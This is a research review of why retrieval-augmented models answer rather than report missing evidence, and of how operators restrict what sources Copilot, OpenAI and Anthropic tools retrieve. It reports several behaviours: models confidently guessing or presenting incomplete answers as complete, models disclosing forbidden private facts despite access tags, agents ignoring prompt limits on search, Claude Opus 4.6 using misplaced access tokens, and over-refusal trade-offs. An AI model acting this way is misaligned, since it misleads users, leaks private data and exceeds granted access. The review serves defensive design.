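The way researchers create a gap in the evidence also affects how easy it is to notice. Chen and colleagues measured this with a crude check that only counts how many of a question's words appear in the passage. They used it to compare answerable and unanswerable questions for the same passages, where guessing would identify the answerable one half the time. The check identified it in 99.3% of comparisons when the unanswerable question was about something unrelated, but in only 57.3% when someone had written that question about the passage. A model could therefore do very well on unrelated questions without understanding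 what the passage lacked.

Removing a passage can also leave a clue that evidence is missing. In one dataset, the number of passages alone distinguished sufficient from insufficient evidence in 89.1% of comparisons. Translation also affects results. Llama-3.1-8B correctly handled 60% of LIT-RAGBench's unanswerable questions in Japanese and 83% in English.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable because the questions and scoring stay the same. They support the conclusions that models from the same year differ greatly, and that a model that answers fewer unanswerable questions may also refuse more answerable ones. Some newer models also do much better than older ones, as GPT-5 did with missing charts, though a later release can partly reverse such a gain, as GPT-5.2 did.

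None of these tests includes a model from the second half of 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. That would be right for the employee who asked about part-time leave, provided the model treats the missing policy page as more than a routine gap. But OpenAI is describing its own product, and it gives no rate to compare with GPT-5's 9%.

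## Why do models answer instead of saying what is missing?

Models can abstain, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on nearly every unanswerable question in LIT-RAGBench. Researchers have proposed four reasons why models so often answer anyway: most tests reward guessing, related text makes a model more likely to answer, models fill gaps with what they memorized in training, and a model's internal signal of what it knows can be wrong.

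These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them differs. Experiments have shown directly that related text and the internal signal can change whether some models abstain. The argument about tests combines a proof about scores with an inference about how developers train models. The evidence on memory comes mostly from watching how agents search.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this makes guessing the best policy. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, and developers who train and choose models by these scores will favour the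 one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented details. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess is still the only response that might earn the point when the search finds nothing conclusive.

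Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test designer picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the chance of being right, exceeds the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6.

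| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Ordinary scoring counts only correct answers, so it puts o4-mini slightly ahead. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

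Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scoring rule affects which safeguards look worthwhile in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in Nature. They put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models.

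The proof that guessing maximises an ordinary score is sound, but Kalai and colleagues only infer that such scores cause models to guess. They did not train similar models under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers can also counter the incentive to guess, with little loss of accuracy, by training models to abstain even while the popular benchmarks stay the same. GPT-5 was far less likely than o3 to give confident answers about missing charts, and gpt-5-thinking-mini was only two points less accurate than o4-mini while making about a third as many errors.

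Besides benchmarks, the incentive may come from ratings of models' answers by people or other models, which developers often use in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a research overview, warns that human raters often prefer confident answers, so this training can reward them whether or not they are correct. It also warns that AI judges tend to favour longer answers.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

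If a model guesses because its instructions don't mention a penalty for wrong answers, stating one should make it guess less. The four models in the Nature study abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Smaller models hardly respond to the size of the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. The prompt stated a threshold and the equivalent credit for abstaining. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention,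 but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

The wording of the rule mattered much more than the number in it. When Moon expressed the 75% rule in other ways, the models abstained between 10% and 35% of the time. When they were given permission to abstain but no threshold, they abstained 55% of the time. An operator who adds such a line and sees abstentions rise can't conclude that the model is now weighing its chances of being right.

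*I-CALM* (2026) used a prompt that offered 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Moon reports that the models in that study responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

These findings weaken the idea that a penalty in the prompt is enough, at least for small models, but they don't refute the argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues expect new scoring rules to work mainly by changing which models developers build and choose, and a test of existing models can't show whether that would happen. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question.

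### Related text makes models readier to answer

Scoring can't fully explain why a model abstains on a question when it has no documents but answers when given unhelpful ones, because its training is the same in both cases. In Joren and colleagues' tests, models abstained less once they had documents, and Gemma's wrong answers rose sharply when those documents were insufficient.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied the effect of search with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones were of three kinds:

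- Nobody knows the answer, as with "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- The question has a false premise, as with "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- The question leaves out something necessary, as with "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state.

The researchers, from Apple and Duke University, tested nine models on the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Search raised the average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the scores without search.

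One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the fall in abstention. It abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. Across the other eight models, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. Search therefore usually had a small effect in this test, although the models were already poor at abstaining without it. They did worst when a question left something out, abstaining on only 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it.

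When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling, while its accuracy on answerable ones peaked at a limit of around seven searches. GPT-4o-mini abstained less after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, but its abstention rate stayed stable or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones. An employee who has already received several good answers may therefore be more likely to get an unsupported one.

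Whether a model abstains seems to depend more on the content of the retrieved text than on the act of searching. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that appeared to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for example by describing the matter as unknown. The six models tested abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the sorted documents appeared to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none.

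But documents of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of the search results. People mostly write down what they know and rarely list what they leave out. In the parental leave example, whoever wrote the page for full-time staff had no reason to mention that it doesn't cover part-time staff, so the model has to detect that gap without being told.

The comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference, because the questions differed too. A famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise as unsolved, and there are also likely to be pages describing it that way. When the researchers added invented documents indicating that the questions had no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points on average. They suspect the new documents ranked too low for the models to see them often, or that other documents outweighed them.

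The researchers also tested a noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia removed. Average abstention was 50.1%, almost the same as with up-to-date Wikipedia (50.2%) and higher than with live web search (46.5%). Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help a model recognise that a question has no answer, whereas live web search returns plenty of text that seems to contain one. This would fit Gemma's errors but is only a suggestion.

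These questions have no definite answer as worded, so no search could have supplied one. In a workplace, the answer often exists in a document that the search missed. Models may respond differently in these two situations, and Joren and colleagues' results are better evidence for the workplace case.

### Searching for what the model already suspects

What a search agent's model learned in training can influence its research before it opens a page. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) investigated whether search agents discover answers or mostly look for evidence to confirm an initial guess.

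Six models first attempted questions from existing tests without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, although the test is supposed to require long web searches. Across four tests, the models' scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%.

For every model examined, the key information in more than half of the search queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in something it had retrieved. The share exceeded 60% later in the search. Even when agents found a document that supported the right answer, its evidence appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

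Agents can reasonably start from a guess, as human researchers do when they test hunches, but a search built around a guess risks finding text that seems to confirm it. Suppose an agent suspects that a company's part-time staff get 12 weeks of parental leave and searches for "12 weeks parental leave". It will easily find the US government's fact sheet and may never look for the company's own page on part-time staff.

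In another test, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. They removed every document that supported a right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones, and let the agents search as usual. The agents did worse than they had with no tools.

| Model | Correct without tools | Correct when searching without the supporting documents |
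|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

Unhelpful search results can thus stop an agent from giving a right answer it would have given from memory. The test doesn't show that the agents gave confident wrong answers instead. In the test without tools, the prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the usual prompt for searching asked for rigorous research and told agents to note uncertainty. The scoring also counted a missing answer as wrong, so part of the drop could come from agents that honestly reported finding nothing instead of inventing an answer.

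Fan and colleagues see the drop as a weakness because they think a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds no support for it. An operator who wants answers only from company documents would prefer the agent to discard that answer and report the gap. The researchers would have had to count wrong answers and abstentions separately to find out which agents did this.

To reduce the influence of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. The sources included news reports, film and game databases, sports results, earthquake records and notices of software flaws. Three people tried each question, and the researchers discarded it if anyone solved it within half an hour. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (2026) also draws its questions from recent news to separate what models retrieve from what they learned in training.

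Without tools, all 11 models tested on the new questions scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4), 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. The new questions were probably not harder to research, since people solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. A likely reason for the gap is that the models could no longer draw on memory. Leaks may also have raised the BrowseComp scores, since agents have found the answers online. The scores don't measure how often the agents confidently gave wrong answers.

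A model answering from memory can give a wrong answer as easily and fluently as a right one. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict likely text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why this leads to invented facts even if every training document is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, then after this stage the model is expected to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training can teach it to abstain.

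### An internal signal for familiar names

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some indication that it lacks a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in two small Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and saw similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, each often responding to one recognisable thing.

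Researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four subjects, some of the models' internal features responded almost exclusively to known names and others to unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

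The researchers then changed these features to see whether the models would behave differently. They asked the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about names it didn't know. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer almost every time, and even refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom the model had previously declined to discuss.

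The "unknown" feature works partly by reducing attention to a name in the model components that normally retrieve facts about it. The experiments changed this feature directly, so they are good evidence that it affects refusals, at least in small models from 2024. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested.

In principle, the signal can easily mislead a model because it reflects whether the model recognises a name, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. It might know several of Bong Joon-ho's films but not his birth year, and the "known" feature could then make it more likely to answer when it should abstain. This is an inference from how the features work. Ferrando and colleagues caused the misfires themselves and didn't measure how often they happen naturally. They also didn't test questions accompanied by retrieved passages, which are full of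 names and terms related to the question and could plausibly make a model treat missing information as known.

A model's confidence may also be a useful signal that the model fails to act on properly. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. According to Moon's summary, a model's confidence predicted whether it would abstain, and in one model it helped cause the decision. But the models did not follow the thresholds they were given. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%.

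Moon tested this step separately by telling models the probability that an answer was right. If the probability is 70%, a model should answer when the threshold for answering is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 small models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three percentage points. Knowing their own limits better would therefore not be enough to make these models abstain when they should.

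### Why readers miss the gap

People pay attention when an answer expresses doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) showed participants explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed uncertainty. The uncertainty wording strongly affected participants' confidence in an answer, whichever model had written it. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that pads an unsupported answer with background could therefore make it more convincing without adding evidence.

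Readers who see one answer at a time may not notice a poor explanation. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), 99 people rated an assistant's responses, some with a deliberately false explanation. Their ratings of trust, competence and usefulness did not differ significantly between types of explanation, and differences appeared only when they ranked the types against one another. Users of a workplace assistant normally get one answer, with nothing to compare it to.

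Citations can make this problem worse. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust usually fell when people checked the references and found them inaccurate, but users rarely check systematically.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers to shorter and simpler questions only very slightly more (correlations of −0.04 with length and −0.06 with complexity).

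Marking uncertainty more precisely doesn't always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words or word fragments with marks on the whole answer and on the relations between its parts. Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because readers take unmarked words as confirmed, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The other two kinds did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers.

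None of these experiments tested whether readers notice that a document is missing, so they provide only indirect evidence about that problem. The employee who asked about part-time leave would get the answer "16 weeks" with a link to a real, current page that contains the number 16. To spot the error, they would have to open the page, see that it covers only full-time staff, and realise that another page must exist.

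## What keeps retrieval within the intended sources?

Operators can control what material reaches a model, though they can't easily change how readily it guesses. They can leave documents out of the index, filter search results by permission or label, restrict which websites the model can reach, and limit an agent's network access and tools. When these controls work, the model never receives the excluded material. Operators can also tell the model in its prompt what not to use, but the model may still use it.

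### Leaving material out of the index

A search can't return a passage that isn't in the index. If someone had removed the old handbook, the staff assistant could not have answered "six weeks" from it. But removal fails if a copy survives elsewhere, such as in an email attachment. Removal also affects everyone, including an employee who needs to know what the handbook promised in 2023. In Microsoft 365, administrators can archive an inactive site. According to Microsoft, users then can't open it until someone reactivates it.

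Administrators first have to find the sites that need attention. In November 2026, Microsoft described new governance features, including an AI assistant for administrators that lists overshared, inactive and ownerless sites and helps start reviews or archiving. Microsoft also reported that Copilot cites SharePoint more than any other content source, so cleaning up these sites could improve many answers. However, inactivity is a poor sign that a document is out of date. A leave policy may stay correct for years without an edit, and a team may keep editing a draft the company has rejected.

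### Filtering before or after ranking

Permission filtering can happen before or after the search engine ranks the passages, and the order can decide whether the model receives the answer.

Suppose the employee asks how many weeks of parental leave part-time staff get, and the assistant gives the model the ten passages closest to her question. Seven of them come from the personnel department's case notes, which she isn't allowed to open. The current policy page for part-time staff, which she is allowed to read, ranks eleventh, so the model doesn't receive it.

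If the software ranks before it filters, it takes the top ten passages, deletes the seven case notes and gives the model the remaining three, which don't contain the answer. If it filters first, it removes the case notes before ranking. The same three passages then rank first to third and the policy page moves up to fourth, so the model can answer "ten weeks".

Software that filters passages after retrieval can reduce this problem by retrieving more of them. If it had retrieved 50 passages instead of ten, the policy page would have remained after filtering. But no fixed number works for everyone, because the filter could remove nearly all 50 for an employee with very few permissions.

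Filtering after the search is also riskier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the easiest method to build and the weakest, because the search has already retrieved the forbidden passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. In its example, an insurance officer may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. The paper suggests storing access details with each passage, filtering on them during the search, and filtering again afterwards as a backup. The most restricted claims go in a separate index. Separate indexes are a strong barrier, but they require duplicate copies of shared documents, and their number grows quickly as groups with different permissions overlap.

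Early filtering depends on those stored access details being up to date. When a permission changes, the software has to update every affected passage, and until it does, the filter applies the old permission.

Several experiments favour fixed permission checks over filters that judge what a text is about. In *ARBITER* (2025), a fixed filter had better precision and recall than filters that used language models. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG systems, cites a test in which permission rules inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The difference is only about two queries, so it doesn't prove that leaks can't happen. The survey also cites filters for confidential company material whose recall fell to about 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about. Some other defences were still vulnerable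 when 5% to 10% of the documents were mislabelled.

A filter also needs a safe fallback when nothing matches. *AMU* (2026), a memory system for chatbots, first narrows its search to relevant records, but searches the whole store if it finds none. That is sensible when the filter only improves relevance, but in a permission filter it would let users who aren't allowed to see any records search all of them.

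### How Microsoft 365 excludes content from Copilot

Permission filtering doesn't help when too many people have permission to open a file. Microsoft 365 has further controls for this, but their exclusions can have many exceptions.

Restricted Content Discovery is a setting that applies to a whole SharePoint site. Copilot finds SharePoint files through Microsoft's search engine, and the setting excludes the site's files from the results, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) explains. Employees with access can still open the files directly. The files also stay in the index, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, so that other tools, such as those for finding legal evidence, continue to work. Microsoft intends the setting to protect high-risk sites while an organisation corrects their permissions.

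For about two years, the setting had an exception for files that the user had recently viewed, edited or shared, so a restructuring plan that a manager had just opened could still appear in that manager's Copilot answers. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would close this gap by the end of the month. On a site with more than 500,000 items, a change to the setting may still take over a week to reach Copilot, and any salary files on the site could remain retrievable during that time.

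Restricted SharePoint Search limits Copilot and company-wide search to an approved list of sites. Microsoft capped the list at 100 sites at launch. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* notes that employees can still use Copilot with files they own or have opened.

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules exclude individual files and emails by their sensitivity label. Until 2026, these rules covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, because the software behind Copilot looked up each label through the file's online address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Microsoft changed the Office programs to read the label from the file and pass it on directly, wherever the file is stored. It expected to finish the rollout by May.

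| Control | What it excludes | What Copilot may still use |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Sites that are not on the approved list | The user's own files and files the user has opened before |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Files on the chosen sites | OneDrive files, and a document the user has open |
| DLP rule for labels | Files and emails with the chosen labels | Unlabelled items, calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, and files uploaded into a prompt |

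A DLP rule change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, according to Microsoft, and an excluded file may still appear among an answer's citations. The rules also depend on a person or software labelling the files. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) gives a limit of 500,000 automatically labelled files per organisation per day, so labelling 20 million files would take 40 days. A software error can also make a correct rule fail on a correctly labelled item, as happened with the emails in Sent Items.

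By November 2026, the DLP rules also covered Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for multi-step tasks, and administrators could apply them to a single region or department. Hoitingh still listed files uploaded into prompts as a known gap. Another optional rule, described in itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, keeps emails from outside the organisation out of Copilot's source material. This reduces the risk from untrusted senders, but it can also exclude suppliers' quotations and customers' complaints, which usually arrive as external emails.

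### Allowed and blocked websites

An operator can limit a web search to a list of allowed sites or block specific sites. Blocking only works against sites the operator already distrusts. Nobody would have thought to block Thomas Germain's personal website before it published the hot-dog ranking, but a list of allowed news sites would have excluded it.

Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can allow up to 100 domains or block up to 100, and each entry includes its subdomains, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. An older version doesn't support these filters. It also ignores the setting that limits searches to saved pages, so it accesses the live web even when that setting is on. An operator therefore has to check both the tool version and the domain list.

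Anthropic's tools accept a list of allowed sites or a list of blocked sites, but not both in the same request. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the search tool accepts entries for part of a site, such as "example.com/forum". The fetch tool, which opens a page at a given address, compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. If an operator blocks "example.com/forum", the search tool will leave out the forum, but the fetch tool can apparently still open it.

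Filters may also fail unpredictably. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. The problem did not recur when the developer ran the tests two or three more times, and another person could not reproduce it. This is weak evidence of a fault, but operators can check for blocked domains themselves because OpenAI's tool can return every URL the model consulted, including those it didn't cite.

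Even a filter that works perfectly can be too coarse. A list of allowed sites could reasonably include a government domain, but it would then let through the US fact sheet that led to the wrong answer of "12 weeks".

### Network and tool access

A filter on the search tool doesn't necessarily restrict an agent that can also run code, since the agent may be able to download a blocked page with a command. The operator then has to restrict the network connection as well. In the desktop version of Claude, administrators can list up to 200 permitted hosts or allow all hosts. According to Anthropic, if they allow all hosts on Mac and Linux computers without also limiting which folders Claude may use, the program no longer isolates the commands that Claude runs in coding sessions.

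Agents also retrieve material through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. By default, anyone who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can connect it to any MCP server, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. Administrators can restrict this with lists of allowed and forbidden servers. For research that uses both public pages and private records, OpenAI advises running the web searches and the private lookups in separate requests, so that a malicious web page has less opportunity to influence what the model does with the private records.

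These lists don't help much if an agent can find a valid login, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it used misplaced access tokens at Anthropic. Operators also need to keep such logins where the agent can't get to them.

### Why an instruction is weaker than an exclusion

If a developer builds an agent without the web search tool, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn the tool on, according to OpenAI's guide for agents. If the tool is available but the prompt forbids its use, the restriction works only if the model follows that instruction every time. A long conversation, a strict request for an answer or a fruitless search elsewhere might lead the model to search the web anyway.

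*MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested whether models withhold private information they have been given. It simulated 50 people over 15 days, each with a personal assistant that had access to that person's conversations. In a typical question, Bob asks Charlie's assistant what Alice said about her medical appointment. When given the exact conversations that contained the private facts, five open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters disclosed those facts in 75% to 99% of the cases where they should have withheld them.

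Zhang and Ma then tagged each item in the prompt to show whether access was allowed or denied. The models still disclosed 71% to 99% of the forbidden facts. These were fairly small models, and a leading model with a carefully written instruction would probably do better. But the operator would have to measure how much better, and again after every model change.

When the assistants had to search for the conversations themselves, they disclosed the forbidden facts at most 19% of the time. When they kept a fact private, it was mostly because they had failed to find it. Explicit refusals on grounds of access made up only 0.6% of these responses. With one keyword search method, the right conversation was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the forbidden requests. A better search engine could therefore make such an assistant disclose more forbidden facts.

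Instructions are still useful for distinctions that a filter can't make. An operator might want a staff assistant to use government websites for questions about legal minimums but not for questions about company policy. Both kinds of question need the same tool, so the model has to judge which kind it has received.

### Choosing among permitted sources

After the exclusions are applied, several permitted documents may still match the same query, such as two editions of a handbook. Standard retrieval has no built-in way to record authors or enforce versions, so *ContextNest* (2026) argues that operators must add a separate layer to do both.

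One simple method is to include a document's details, such as the company and year, in the text that the embedding model converts into a vector. A paragraph about rising revenue may mention neither, so its vector is close to those of similar paragraphs in other reports. Adding them moves the vector closer to those of questions about that company and year. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on American company filings and found that it consistently improved retrieval with two embedding models. Company names and years helped most, while section titles helped only modestly.

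*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found a similar benefit from indexing each paragraph of a research paper together with the paper's title. All five models tested gave better answers. The researchers changed only the index, not how the models received the passages, so the improvement must have come from better retrieval.

Labels can also travel with a passage into the prompt, but their effects there are less consistent. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) compared several kinds:

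- Dates helped. Showing when a fact was valid raised accuracy by 23.5 percentage points with the researchers' own annotations, and by 8 points with less precise dates from Wikidata, a public database.
- Source names had mixed effects. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on MuSiQue, although about 40% of that gain came from removing an unhelpful field at the same time. On TempLAMA, a test of facts that change over time, accuracy fell by 4 points.
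- Confidence scores had no effect. The researchers inverted every score, so that the most reliable passages had the lowest ones, and accuracy stayed the same.

An operator who considers a source unreliable should remove it or rank it lower, because a low score beside the passage may have no effect. The gain from source names may also have a drawback. The models never explicitly used the names on MuSiQue, and the researchers suggest that a credible name may make a model more likely to fill gaps from its training memory.

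Retrieved passages also need to match the date or version in question. *VersionRAG* (2025) selects passages by the version that the question concerns. Its test sets include 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about five British Acts of Parliament at different dates. The legal questions are harder because an amendment may change only a few words in a long, repetitive text and has no release notes. For web pages, Anthropic's search tool reports when a site was last updated, but a recent update doesn't mean that the relevant paragraph is current.

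Operators can also rank sources by authority, so that the personnel department's page comes before a colleague's summary of it. Orchestry, a company that sells software for managing Microsoft 365, lists "SharePoint Authoritative Sites" among the controls that affect what Copilot retrieves and prioritises. The experiments above tested dates, titles and source names, not ranking by authority, so they don't show how much this setting improves answers.

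### What narrower sources cost

Any exclusion can remove the only passage that supports an answer. Microsoft warns that overusing Restricted Content Discovery leaves Copilot with less material and leads to "inaccurate or incomplete results". In the test that removed the supporting documents from the collection, search agents did worse than they did with no tools at all.

Suppose that, in every 1,000 questions, new exclusions prevent 15 answers based on outdated pages but remove the only supporting passage for 50 other questions. A model that answers 40% of the questions for which it lacks sufficient evidence, as Phi-4 did, would then give about 20 new unsupported answers, so the exclusions would do more harm than good. A model that answers only 10% of such questions would give five, and the exclusions would be worthwhile. Restricting sources more tightly therefore requires a model that is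 better at abstaining when it lacks evidence. The operator has to exclude forbidden files, however, even if the answers get worse.

An AI system can give a seriously misleading answer even when its permission filter works correctly. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) describes a reviewer who asks whether a company should go ahead with a deal. The documents the reviewer is allowed to read support a cautious yes, but a restricted memo reveals an uninsured liability that should block the deal. One of the permitted documents mentions that restricted material exists, so a careful model could report that its evidence is incomplete.

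Tallam wrote 72 tasks of this kind, some with all the necessary evidence and some without. In early results for 21 business deals with missing evidence, GPT-4o presented an incomplete answer as complete for one deal (4.8%). Claude Opus never did so, while a smaller Claude model often did. The benchmark's 100% failure rate for "silent filtering" comes from a script written never to mention gaps, so it doesn't measure how real models behave.

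The software can help by notifying the user of the exclusion. In March 2025, an article on Office 365 for IT Pros instead praised Copilot's DLP rules for leaving no trace of a sensitive document. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026), on the same site, describes how Copilot now shows a notice when it leaves out relevant content because of the organisation's policy. The organisation can choose where the accompanying link leads.

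An employee who sees such a message knows that the answer may be incomplete and whom to ask. But if she asked about redundancies in her department and learns that Copilot has withheld relevant content, she could infer that some are planned. The general notice that accompanied Restricted SharePoint Search reveals less, because it appears whatever the question is, but it doesn't show which answers are affected.

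### Training memory remains available

No retrieval filter can stop a model from using what it learned in training. OpenAI's search tool is optional by default, so a model may answer without using it. Claude also answers without searching when a question seems to concern established facts, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. A list of allowed websites has no effect on answers given without a search.

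Developers can require OpenAI's models to search, but a model can still ignore the results. Abbas and colleagues found that models made some claims from memory even when the passages contained a different value. A strict filter could make this more likely. If no permitted page matches a query, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list rather than an error, and the model still has to respond. It might report that it found nothing, or it might answer "12 weeks" from memory. The operator has to check the answer against the retrieved passages to catch the second response.

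## What makes a system notice a gap and say so?

Suppose every exclusion has worked and the staff assistant's search returns only the current page on full-time leave. The system still has to detect that this page doesn't answer a question about part-time staff. Software can check the passages before the model writes anything, developers can train the model to abstain, and a second model can compare the finished answer with its sources. The leave question is hard for all of these methods because the page is current, on topic and gives a number of weeks.

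### Checking the passages before the model answers

The simplest check is to ask a language model whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for this, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Agreement fell to 87% when the researchers removed the one worked example from the prompt. They made the cases difficult on purpose, often by including passages that named the right person or place but lacked the necessary fact.

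A smaller model, FLAMe, agreed with people in 88% of cases. It can't read long texts, so the researchers split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and called the context sufficient if any one chunk was. This could miss an answer that combines facts from two chunks. Checking whether the text contained the known right answer gave 81% agreement, but a system in use doesn't have that answer to look for.

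Asking a large model about every question adds cost and delay. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced RINSE, a scorer that runs on a single graphics processor and needs only the question and the passages. It adds up three signals:

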